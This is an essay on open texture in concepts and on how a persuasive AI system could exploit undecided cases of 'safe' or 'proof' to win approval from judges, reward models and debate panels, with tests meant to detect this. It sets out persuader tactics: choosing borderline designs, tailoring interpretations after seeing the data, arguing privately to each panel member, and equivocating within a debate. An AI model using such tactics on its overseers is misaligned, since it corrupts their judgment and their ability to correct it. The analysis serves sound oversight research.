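# How a Persuasive AI Could Exploit Open Concepts Such as "Safe", "Valid" and "Proof", and Which Oversight Designs Resist It

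## Open texture: when a concept does not settle a new case

A concept has open texture when cases can arise that nobody foresaw and that its past use neither includes nor excludes. The idea comes from the philosophy of language and later became a standard topic in the philosophy of law, because courts have to apply old words to new things. It also matters for AI oversight. People who check an AI system's work ask whether a design is safe, an argument is valid or a text is a proof, and they answer with concepts they learned from earlier cases. A system that gains from a favourable answer may get one by producing a case that those concepts do not settle and then arguing that they cover it.

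### Waismann's cat and Hart's park

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He called it *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts, in German. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) notes that the philosopher William Kneale suggested the English name.

In one of Waismann's examples, someone checks the statement that there is a cat next door by going to look, stroking the animal and hearing it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. A closer look at the animal would not settle whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Neither would a survey of how people have used the word "cat", since nobody ever used it with such a creature in mind. Waismann made the same point with a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but also emits a new sort of radiation.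 Such things do not happen, but Waismann thought that their possibility was enough to show that these concepts do not settle every case.

Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define open texture. A predicate P has it if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P holds of *a*. They also observe that many of these undecided cases arise when a presupposition behind the ordinary use of a word fails. Their example, taken from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, is "mother". For a long time people could assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Reproductive technology separated the two roles, and the established use of "mother" did not settle which woman the word applied to.

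Philosophers dispute how far open texture reaches. Many hold that a word like "gold" refers to whatever shares a certain underlying nature, so science will eventually classify the strange samples. Shapiro and Roberts take no side, but they point out that people also classify things for purposes other than science. It is also hard to see what underlying nature "safe" could refer to, as "gold" might refer to an element. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann conflates what a word means with what anyone can know. That objection is fair to the cat example, which begins as a puzzle about verification, but the definition above avoids it.

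The other standard example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly forbids an automobile, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. New inventions keep adding to the penumbra. A judge can use logic to work out what follows from an interpretation of "vehicle", but not to choose the interpretation, so someone has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

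The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* entry describes one such court case, *Garner v Burr* (England, 1951). A statute made it an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres, and Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and pulled it behind a tractor. Everyone involved knew what "vehicle" means, but the courts disagreed about whether the coop was one. The magistrates acquitted Burr, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was one for the purposes of this Act, which Parliament had passed partly to protect road surfaces.

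Even the core may rest on more than wording. In *Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) returns to an objection to Hart from Lon Fuller, who imagined somebody wanting to set up a truck in perfect working order as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller doubted that anyone could say whether the rule against vehicles in the park covers it without asking what the rule is for. The "past use" of a concept should therefore include the purposes for which people used it.

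*H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that Waismann had extreme, hypothetical circumstances in mind, while Hart was mainly making a policy argument for leaving judges some discretion. In AI oversight, the cases can be as strange as Waismann's, and someone with authority still has to rule on them, as Hart's judges do.

### Four things it is easily confused with

In this report, a case is settled if past use of the concept decides it, and open if competent users could go either way without misusing the word. This definition of "open" follows Shapiro's *Vagueness in Context* (2006), which applies it to vague words and borrows Waismann's term "open texture" for it. The literature therefore doesn't cleanly separate vagueness from open texture, though Waismann did. "Tall" is vague because a man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not, but people who need a boundary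 can agree on one, say 1.835 metres. With open texture, nobody knows in advance which case the concept will next fail to settle, so nobody can write a rule for that case beforehand.

Ambiguity is simpler. "Child" can mean somebody's offspring or a young person, and a speaker who has caused confusion can say which of the two she meant. (Equivocation, the trick of using one word in two senses within one argument, depends on her not saying.)

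A plain error differs from an open case. Suppose a park bans vehicles and its keeper lets in a family car because it is electric. The keeper is wrong, since past use of the word "vehicle" already settles the case. If an AI system talks a judge into a mistake of this kind, the failure is serious, but an evaluator can at least count it.

Ordinary expert disagreement is the situation most easily mistaken for an open case. Two radiologists may differ over a shadow on a scan until a biopsy shows which of them was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry explains the difference by distinguishing relative from absolute borderline cases. In a relative case, the question is clear but the means of answering it are inadequate. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. In an absolute case, no method of inquiry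 would help, because the question itself is incomplete. Sometimes the evidence can never be obtained, a problem that *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studies in the prediction of recovery after cardiac arrest. For such a patient the outcome is unknown, whereas the court had all the relevant facts about Burr's chicken coop.

Open cases can also be hard to recognize. *Vagueness, Response Dependence and Rule Following* (2005) contrasts two situations. In the first, someone is given an invented word, "dommal", with one sufficient condition for being a dommal and one necessary condition. Asked about a cat that meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, the person will say that there is no basis for a verdict. In the second, competent speakers are asked about a borderline case of "bald". Most do have opinions, but these are weak, unstable and at odds with one another. A panel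 facing an open case may likewise see only a split vote.

### Judges, reward models and debate

In AI oversight, a judge is the person, panel or other model whose verdict rewards or approves a system's output. Because human verdicts are slow and expensive, developers train a reward model, which learns from a collection of judges' verdicts and then scores the system's outputs during training in the judges' place. How the judges decided a few open cases can then affect the scores of many outputs that no person looks at.

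Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for outputs that are too hard for a judge to assess unaided. Two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which the researchers call central and leave to experiment. They compare the game to Go, where a novice cannot judge a champion's move but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score at the end. They also plan for a reward model to replace the human judge in most debates.

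The comparison with Go is limited because the rules of Go determine the score, while a debate about whether some new thing is safe ends with a person deciding whether the word "safe" applies. If the concept does not settle the case, the two sides can disagree without either one lying.

Capable systems make such cases more common. People formed their concepts around things they had met or could easily imagine, and most human work stays fairly close to those things. A system that exceeds human ability has less reason to stay close to them, and properties that always used to occur together can occur separately in what it produces, as happened with "mother". Such systems were already hard to evaluate for other reasons. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) found no entirely satisfactory approach for systems that outdo humanity's collective efforts at a task.

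Written rules have the same weakness. Law is indeterminate partly because people must apply it to unanticipated situations, and any rules in natural language share this problem, including those that developers now use to align AI (*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, 2026). Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, likens training data to precedent: a judge and a model both extend the pattern of past decisions to a new case, and sometimes past decisions support several extensions equally well. A human judge can then stop and think about justice or policy, but a reward model returns a score regardless. That score in effect selects one of the extensions, and nobody may notice.

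### Exploitation and honest innovation

*Metis AI* (2026), which applies Hart's idea to the tasks people hand to AI, treats open texture and adversarial pressure as separate properties, so a task can have one without the other. Trouble starts when a task has both and the judge faces a persuader, an AI system that gains from a favourable verdict and argues for it.

Suppose a panel reviews food additives. Every additive it has approved made nobody ill, and its effects ended when people stopped eating it. Every additive it has rejected made somebody ill. An AI system now proposes one that makes nobody ill but permanently changes people's gut bacteria, and parents pass the change on to their children. This additive is safe if "safe" means only that nobody falls ill, but not if it also means that people can end the effects by stopping. Both meanings give the same answer for every earlier additive,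 and suppose that competent toxicologists could accept either.

Let S be the set of settled cases, and let v(x) be the verdict, in or out, that past use gives for each x in S. An admissible extension is a function f that gives a verdict on every possible case and satisfies f(x) = v(x) for all x in S. A case is open when admissible extensions give it different verdicts. With k open cases there are up to 2^k patterns of verdicts, so ten open cases allow as many as 1,024. Requiring like cases to be treated alike will reduce that number, but a persuader still has a choice if two patterns remain.

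S has to contain more than the cases somebody has already ruled on. Next year's model of car is a settled case under the park rule, although no court has considered it. Without that proviso every new case would be open, since some function always fits a finite record. (This is one way to take Wittgenstein's remark, which *Metis AI* quotes, that any course of action can be made out to accord with a rule.)

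An extension is exploitative when the system picks it because the system benefits, although other admissible extensions fit past use equally well. The sign of this is that the system would have argued for the stricter reading of "safe" if that reading had benefited it more. The system can do this without telling the panel anything false about the additive. It also does not need anything like a plan, because training that rewards approval will strengthen whatever habits of argument win approval.

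Honest innovation also extends concepts to new cases, and a good oversight method should leave room for it. Shapiro and Roberts list the usual ways a community handles a new case: it can simply decide, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Mathematicians, too, have revised what they accept as a proof. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words for the concepts that AI systems form, and cites researchers who extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Nobody had to stretch the meaning of an old word to get those concepts accepted, and a grandmaster can try an idea out on the board.

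The Stanford entry on vagueness lists simplicity, conservativeness (keeping most of the standard uses) and fruitfulness as respectable standards for drawing a new boundary, but not who benefits from it. The entry also says that someone changes the topic if they settle whether removing one head of a two-headed man counts as decapitation by simply stipulating a meaning for "decapitate". An honest innovator can admit that a use is new and explain why it is worth having. But an honest scientist and a persuader may recommend the same reading of "safe" in the same words, so a judge cannot tell them apart from the text. It makes more sense to ask how the verdict would change if the circumstances did.

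### Three tests in place of an answer key

The usual measure of an oversight method is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the correct answers. If an open case has no correct answer, a verdict on it can't be scored this way.

Evaluators often assume that each item has one right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers check a language model that stands in for human raters. The standard procedure reduces several human ratings of an item to one "gold" label and counts how often the model agrees with it. But human ratings differ for at least three reasons: people interpret the task differently, their attention lapses, and those who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable must pick one if the form offers only those two options. The alternative is to let raters mark every answer they consider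 reasonable. In a test of five commercial models rating the toxicity of online comments, the model selected by the standard procedure performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several right answers.

Grading the form of an argument does not settle a case that the concept leaves open. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes training legal AI with formally verified law as the reward, describes checking the structure of open-textured analysis as promising. Such a check would test whether the argument considers every required factor in the right order, with valid steps between them. This is useful, but two arguments that pass the check could still reach opposite verdicts on the chicken coop.

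What an evaluator can do is vary things that ought to make no difference, and watch the verdict.

1. The verdict should not depend on which answer benefits the persuader. Reward the system for "unsafe" instead of "safe", and it will argue the other way. The panel should rule on the additive as before.
2. The verdict should not depend on the order in which cases arrive. If the panel approves the additive after a run of milder ones and rejects it when it comes first, the sequence has done the work.
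3. The verdict should not depend on the persuader's skill. A more eloquent system with the same facts should get the same ruling.

These three conditions on a method are weak on their own. A panel that rejects everything unfamiliar meets all of them, but it also rejects good products. Accuracy still matters for settled cases, where an evaluator can measure it.

A serious objection is that some open cases do have better and worse answers. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a question of legal rights virtually always has a right answer. Some philosophers of vagueness think that even "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Hart believed that judges in the penumbra have a real choice, but he thought they could make it rationally by considering what the rule was meant to achieve. Perhaps the appeal court did better than the magistrates in *Garner v Burr*. Perhaps anyone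 who thought hard about the purpose of food safety would refuse to call a heritable change to the gut safe.

The tests are compatible with this because they do not treat all answers as equally good. Changing the persuader's reward does not change which answer is better, so a judge who reliably finds the better answer will pass the first test. But the evaluator still has no agreed list of better answers, even if a philosopher gives assurance that they exist.

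The third test needs more care, because a more skilful advocate may persuade by finding better reasons. To check for this, the stronger system can argue each side in turn. If the panel always sides with the stronger system, skill is deciding the verdict. If the panel concludes "unsafe" whichever side has the stronger advocate, the arguments have probably revealed something about the additive.

Dependence on order is harder to judge. Courts deliberately follow precedent, so an early ruling on an open case shapes later ones. The law may well have allowed a decision either way before *Garner v Burr*, but it did not afterwards. Read strictly, the second test would count this against any system of precedent. It seems better to treat dependence on order as a drawback that people may accept for the sake of consistency when cases arrive more or less by chance, and as a much more serious one when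 the persuader chooses which case comes first.

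## How a persuader gains from an open concept

A persuader can choose which case to put before the judge and which reading of the concept to argue for. Choosing the case takes no eloquence, and a small model shows how much it helps the persuader.

### A record with a gap in it

For a given record of past verdicts, call the set of all open cases the disagreement region. If F is the set of admissible extensions, the region is

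D = {x : f(x) ≠ g(x) for some f and g in F}.

A persuader wants a case in D, because there it can argue for a favourable verdict without contradicting any earlier one. (Machine-learning researchers use the same construction to decide which examples a person should label next.)

Suppose a panel certifies controllers, the devices that run industrial machines. It has ruled that controllers with up to 2 failures per million hours are safe and that those with 6 or more are unsafe. Everyone also accepts that failing more often never makes a controller safer. Each admissible extension then amounts to a cut-off between 2 and 6, and every rate between those numbers is open.

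If new controllers had failure rates spread evenly from 0 to 10, 40% of them would be open cases. An evaluator who tested the panel on such a sample would find that the record settled the other 60%, and might be fairly reassured. But a persuader that designs the controller can make every submission an open case. Even a system that generates ten designs at random has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of producing at least one open case, and training that rewards approval and low cost will favour that design if the panel tends to approve it.

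If reliability costs money, the persuader gains most by submitting the worst controller that no past verdict rules out, so a failure rate of 5.9 is a better choice than 3. Suppose the panel calls the 5.9 controller safe and treats its ruling as a precedent. Every rate from 2 to 5.9 then counts as safe too, since a controller that fails less often can't be less safe. The open range shrinks from 4 units to 0.1, so the persuader has won 97.5% of it with one verdict. A ruling of "unsafe" would have settled only the range from 5.9 to 6, and the persuader could have come back with 5.8. This asymmetry exists from the first verdict, and repeated verdicts make it worse. Someone who only wanted to locate the boundary would ask about 4, where either answer halves the range.

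A judge who found every cut-off between 2 and 6 equally reasonable would notice that 5.9 counts as safe under only one-fortieth of that range, so the persuader would still have to argue that 5.9 is safe. The persuader may need less argument if the case has a feature that no earlier case had.

Suppose every controller in the record had a human override, a switch that let an operator stop it. A new controller fails only once in a million hours but has no override. Under one admissible extension of "safe", a controller is safe if it fails rarely enough, while another also requires an override. The two extensions agree on every past case because the override was always there, so the record doesn't favour either. A thousand more verdicts on controllers with overrides would not help to decide between them, although they could easily have narrowed the gap between 2 and 6. Any other feature that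 all past controllers shared could cause the same problem.

This model exaggerates the problem if "the record" means only a list of verdicts, without the purposes behind them. If the panel always wanted controllers that people could stop, then the controller without an override is unsafe, and the case was never open. The engineers on the panel may know this, but a reward model trained only on their verdicts lacks this information. The disagreement region can therefore be much larger for the reward model than for the people it replaces.

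### Arguing about a word as if about the world

The panel could decide an open case either way, so after choosing one, the persuader still has to argue for its reading. One way is to redefine the word. The philosopher Charles Stevenson (1938), in *Persuasive Definitions*, called this move a persuasive definition. It changes what a familiar word describes but keeps the approval or disapproval that goes with it, in order to change what people favour.

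ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* includes one of Stevenson's examples, a conversation about a mutual friend. A says that the friend lacks culture, citing his education, his conversation and his literary references. B answers that the friend is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so a man of far deeper culture than many. B moves the praise in the word "culture" onto other qualities, and doesn't need to dispute anything A has said about the friend's education. ICAR also quotes Stevenson's remark that such definitions usually make a word more precise within the limits of its customary vagueness, and that people may use them unconsciously. In the terms used here, the definer picks an admissible extension.

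A persuader can exploit the word "safe" because calling a thing safe usually means that people may use it. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Charles Leslie Stevenson*). Two engineers may have the same beliefs about a controller and still disagree about whether to run it. If one gets the other to call it safe, the other may come to favor running it without hearing any argument for doing so.

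Stevenson's idea of persuasive definition doesn't depend on his theory that moral words largely express feelings. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, restates it as changing a word's sense or reference while keeping its tone, which can happen wherever tone affects an argument. Not every persuasive definition is a trick. For example, Aberdein accepts Gandhi's definition of victory, which requires leaving the defeated without hatred.

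It is harder to say when such a definition is legitimate. The philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson proposed that nobody may reclassify a word's clear cases, but that people may make the word more precise in its borderline cases if a theory supports the change. Aberdein objects that the definer's own theory may be the only reason those cases are borderline, in which case the definer creates the unclarity and benefits from it.

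An AI persuader can go further, because it can also design the controller for which nobody has a precedent. It is also unlikely to run out of supporting theories. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) identifies the computation needed to generate persuasive messages as a key factor in how hard persuasion is, and a capable system has plenty of computation. But a supporting theory is not enough to pass Aberdein's test. The audience must also recognize the definition for what it is, and the definer must explain why the new sense deserves the old word instead of a new one. The persuader would have to admit that it is proposing to count 5.9 as safe, and explain why it should be called "safe" rather than "fails fewer than six times".

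Often nobody offers a definition, and the speakers just use the word. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation when the two sides argue about how people should use a word by using it in competing ways. They build on an example from Chris Barker, in which a visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in this country, and someone answers, "Feynman is tall." The visitor can already see Feynman across the room, so they learn from the answer how people there use "tall", not how tall Feynman is.

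In Barker's example there is probably a local standard to report. Plunkett and Sundell then imagine two cooks who have tasted the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each says something true by his or her own standard. They still disagree, because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls the dish spicy. Plunkett and Sundell give a similar account of a sports radio debate in which both sides knew what the racehorse Secretariat had won but disagreed about whether he belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century.

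A dispute over the 5.9 controller can work in the same way. Both engineers accept the measured failure rate, but whether the plant switches the machine on depends on whether the controller is called "safe". The dispute sounds like a factual question about the controller, which helps the persuader, because a panel that treats it as one will probably defer to whoever knows most about controllers, and that may well be the AI system. Knowing the failure rate precisely gives nobody special authority over how many failures other people should accept. The panel can check whether the dispute is factual by spending ten minutes describing the controller without the word "safe". If everyone agrees on the description, more measurements are unlikely to settle the dispute.

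Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This warning seems to apply to "safe", since people who argue over it may care far more about the risk than about the word. Plunkett and Sundell, however, separate the topic of a dispute from people's reasons for having it. For example, a couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they need to buy a car. It may not matter much for oversight who is right about the semantics. Either way, the panel is choosing which risks to accept, and the persuader benefits if the panel thinks it is discovering a fact.

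### Choosing the interpretation after seeing the data

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) gives an economic theory of why a judge would accept one reading over another. The persuader and the judge have the same data, and the persuader supplies a model, meaning an account of how likely the data would be under each possible state of the world. Economists usually study persuaders who reveal or withhold information instead.

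The persuader sees the data and then proposes a model. The receiver compares it with her default model, the one she would have used anyway. Let h be the data, m the proposed model, d the default and μ₀ the receiver's prior beliefs about the state of the world. She adopts m if

Pr(h | m, μ₀) ≥ Pr(h | d, μ₀).

The person being persuaded adopts the persuader's model if it makes the data at least as probable as her own model does. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule as if the persuader's model were true, and acts on them.

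Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with an investor and an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor begins by treating every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under the default model, which is also the true one, all the startups have the same success probability, and the investor expects the sixth to succeed with probability 4/7, or 57%. The persuader claims that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups are relevant. That raises the forecast to 4/5, or 80%. The persuader's model also fits the data better, since the entrepreneur's record has a probability of 1/12 (about 8.3%) under it and 1/60 (about 1.7%) under the default. The investor checks both models against the evidence and therefore gives up the true one for a false one.

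The same thing can happen with verdicts. Suppose a second panel has ruled on five controllers and believes that it approves the ones that rarely fail. Under this reading, four of its verdicts each have a probability of 0.8, but the fifth has only 0.2 because the panel rejected a very reliable controller. The product is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.08. The persuader goes through the five files and suggests that the panel has really cared about whether a controller gives warning before it fails. Under this tailored reading, each verdict has a probability of 0.9, and the product is about 0.59, roughly seven times higher. The persuader's new controller fails often but always gives warning first.

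The awkward verdict gave the persuader its opportunity. If the default had assigned 0.95 to each of the five verdicts, the product would have been about 0.77, and the tailored reading would have lost.

### What limits the persuader

A model that fits the data very well can't also change the receiver's mind very much, because data that were to be expected give little reason to revise a belief. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove an exact version of this. They define movement as the largest factor by which a new belief multiplies the prior probability of any state. The best possible fit of a model that produces the new belief is then 1 divided by that movement.

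In their example, Pat thinks that 20% of actively managed funds are good and will invest in one only if the probability that it is good reaches 50%. A particular fund had high returns last year. On Pat's default model, 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns, so the probability of high returns is 35%, and the probability that this fund is good is 43%. A broker might claim that all good funds and no bad ones have high returns. Pat would reject that claim because it gives high returns a probability of only 20%, so it explains them less well than the default model does. The broker could instead claim that all good funds and about 19% of bad ones have high returns. This matches the default's 35% and raises Pat's probability that the fund is good to 57%, which is enough to invest. If Pat had initially thought that only 10% of funds were good, no claim would have worked.

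The same arithmetic applies to the five verdicts. A reading with a fit of 0.59 can multiply the panel's belief in any answer by at most 1.7. If the panel started with a 25% chance that "safe" covers the new controller, this reading could raise that chance only to 42%. But the persuader can use a bolder reading with a lower fit, since it only needs to beat 0.08. A reading with a fit of 0.4 could raise the chance to about 62%. If the panel started at 2.5%, the figure for the 5.9 controller when all cut-offs seem equally reasonable, no reading that beats 0.08 could raise it much past 30%.

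So the receiver's prior beliefs limit the persuader, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the persuader can change those beliefs only by interpreting the data. They also consider a persuader who can propose the prior as well as the model, and who can therefore produce any belief the receiver is willing to entertain. This is worrying for cases with new features. A panel that has certified controllers for twenty years has some idea of how many failures are too many, but it may have no opinion about controllers without an override, and the persuader may supply one.

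More data may not help the receiver. Data that everyone interprets in the same way constrain the persuader, and enough of them will defeat any false claim. But when data are open to interpretation, more of them can help the persuader, because a longer noisy history offers more points at which to claim that something changed. The default also tends to fit a long noisy history badly. A large archive of inconsistent verdicts could therefore make a panel easier to mislead than a small, consistent archive would.

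A persuader can also gain from speaking to people separately. In another example, Oscar gives a 40% chance that the fund is good, and his default assumption is that good and bad funds alike have high returns 64% of the time. The broker can persuade Pat and Oscar with different stories, but no single story will persuade both. The boldest story that Oscar would accept leaves Pat giving only a 38% chance that the fund is good. An AI system that talks privately to each member of a panel has an advantage over one that must make the same argument to all of them.

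### Two persuaders with opposite interests

In this theory, adding a persuader on the other side generally doesn't lead the receiver to the truth. Suppose one persuader wants the receiver's estimate as high as possible, the other wants it as low as possible, and the receiver will entertain any model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that in the only equilibrium she keeps her prior belief. If one side moved her away from it, the other could offer a model that moved her less and so fitted the past better. The winning model makes the past look inevitable, so she learns nothing from it about the future. The investor goes back to a 50% forecast, as if the entrepreneur had no history.

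They apply this result to a jury. If skilled lawyers argue both sides, evidence that is open to interpretation doesn't change the jurors' verdict, but facts that nobody can reinterpret still can.

When the concept is open, the two persuaders would cancel each other out, so the verdict would no longer depend on which of them the panel happened to hear. But the panel would then decide by what it already believed, and its past verdicts would have no influence wherever both sides could reinterpret them. That may be acceptable if the panel already has sensible beliefs about the case, but adding a second persuader doesn't supply them if it has none.

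Letting the panel members talk to one another may have a similar effect. In later work, Schwartzstein and Sunderam study people who exchange interpretations and adopt whichever best explains the data. In many networks, they end up closer to their prior beliefs than they were before the exchange.

An honest opponent is at a disadvantage in such a contest. If the investor will consider any model, a persuader who faces only the true model can push the forecast for the sixth startup to 99%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare this with a "strategic truthteller", who wants the investor to hold the correct belief but will use an untrue model to achieve that. One such model fits the history 29 times better than the true model, and against it the persuader can push the forecast to only 76%. An honest safety reviewer who admits that two of the past verdicts were probably mistakes may be less convincing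 than a persuader who can explain every verdict.

A persuader can also gain by speaking first. In an extension of the jury example, the jurors absorb the prosecutor's account before the defence replies. The prosecutor can then sometimes move them so far towards convicting that no reply will reverse the shift.

### How well this fits expert judges

Experimental evidence supports the main mechanism. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, showed advisers and investors ten years of successes and failures at a hypothetical company that had changed its chief executive once. The adviser told the investor when the change had happened and how likely success was before and after it. The investor then estimated the company's chance of success in the coming year. Some advisers gained from a high estimate, some from a low one and some from an accurate one, and the investors didn't know which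 kind of adviser they had.

Investors moved further towards an adviser's claim when the adviser's story fitted the record better. This worked even when they knew the adviser had no extra information. Advisers adjusted the rest of the story, including the date of the change, to make a biased claim fit. When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the true process behind the data, they chose the adviser's story 49% of the time. A better-fitting rival story made advisers less biased, but none of three interventions meant to protect investors brought them closer to the truth on average.

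However, nobody can be an expert on an invented company. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also assume that receivers do not come up with new models themselves, which is probably where their theory fits experts worst. An experienced engineer would ask about the override without prompting. Experts' advantage will shrink as AI systems produce designs that no engineer would have thought of.

The theory also assumes that receivers ignore the persuader's interests. A panel that knows the system gains from approval could demand that an interpretation fit the data better before believing it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that this kind of scepticism tends to make receivers less sensitive to all data, while still leaving room for misleading models.

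It is less clear that experts are better at allowing for the fact that the persuader chose the model after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that even social scientists find it hard to appreciate this danger fully. They also cite surveys in which over 30% of professional investors use technical analysis, which looks for patterns in past prices and arguably doesn't produce trading profits. Under one such analysis of Amazon's share price, the data were four times as likely as under a random walk, partly because the analyst drew the lines after seeing the prices. Making the persuader speak first does not fully solve the problem. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina finds that persuasion is still possible when the persuader must offer interpretations before knowing what the receiver will observe.

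Another remedy is to test the model on new data. The business book *Good to Great* picked out 11 companies that had made a leap in performance. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculated that the original 30 years of returns were eight times as likely under a model with such a leap as under a model without one. After nearly 20 more years of returns, the data were 25% less likely under the model with the leap. A panel could likewise withhold some of its past verdicts and check whether a proposed reading predicts them. This might well show that the reading about warnings fit five files only by luck. But the test can't distinguish between two admissible extensions, because they agree on every settled case, including the withheld ones.

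The investor in the theory makes a mistake because she rejects the true model. In the first controller example, however, there may be no true cut-off to find, and cut-offs of 3 and 5.95 both fit every past verdict perfectly. A judge who compares readings by their fit therefore has no basis for choosing between them, and the persuader can win without misleading anyone about the facts.

A judge could instead insist on a stricter standard of proof. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) contrasts a naive receiver, who accepts any causal model consistent with the data, with a sophisticated one, who accepts a causal claim only if the data rule out every alternative. A judge who applied the naive standard to concepts would accept the 5.9 controller. A judge who applied the sophisticated standard could not accept any reading of an open case, because another admissible reading always remains. That judge would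 have to abstain even when the new case was an honest innovation.

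## Changing a word's meaning within a single debate

A persuader can equivocate by switching between senses of a word, and in a long argument the judge may not notice. A team at OpenAI repeatedly encountered this problem in the second half of 2019, when it tested debate with people standing in for the AI systems.

### Physics debates between people

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two people who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer and argued honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could use any trick. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. It set the target that high because it wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, which a small statistical edge would not have shown.

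The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Such questions need little mathematics but confuse most people.

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing free text. These debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. The dishonest debater could usually avoid committing to a clear answer. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether a result would still hold if the density of an iceberg varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but pretended not to, and changed the subject by asking a new one.

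The team therefore added structure. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round covered only one disputed claim. After a few rounds the judge had only a narrow point to decide. The structure made it harder to dodge a question but easier to exploit an ambiguous word. A debater had 250 characters for a whole argument, which is rarely enough to explain an unfamiliar concept precisely, and a claim is more ambiguous out of context. The judge couldn't just rule against whoever was ambiguous, because the honest debater had the same limit.

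### One word, two readings

The dishonest argument has two steps:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

X can mean either X₁, which is true but does not imply Y, or X₂, which implies Y but is false. If the opponent disputes X, the debater claims to have meant X₁, and if the opponent disputes that X implies Y, the debater claims to have meant X₂. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

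Their main example comes from a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Suppose the iceberg weighs 9 kilograms and pushes aside 9 litres of water. At first, 7 litres of ice and 2 litres of trapped air are underwater. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the iceberg sinks until 9 litres of ice are underwater. If "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of submerged ice, it rises from 7 litres to 9. If it means the volume of submerged ice and trapped air together, it stays at 9 litres, so nothing spills. The debater needs the first meaning to say that displacement increases and the second to say that an increase makes the tub overflow.

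The honest debater can try to explain this, but the explanation is long and the judge has to remember what the word meant two rounds ago. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining did not work reliably even for displacement, which is a fairly simple concept.

In a second example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the numbers up to 10, where the debater claims five primes instead of four, and then to the claim that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime. But the debater has already counted 5 among the three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5), so adding three and two counts it twice. If "between" excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the claim is false because the only prime in the range is 7.

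### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was cross-examination, which works like this:

1. A debater makes a claim, and the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent asks the copy what the claim meant, in at most 200 characters.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters. It doesn't know which step the opponent plans to attack, or anything else that has happened since.
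4. The opponent may show the judge the question and answer instead of making an argument.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the last step, since more submerged ice doesn't mean more water has been pushed aside. If the copy says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. The copy can't choose the safer answer because it doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack.

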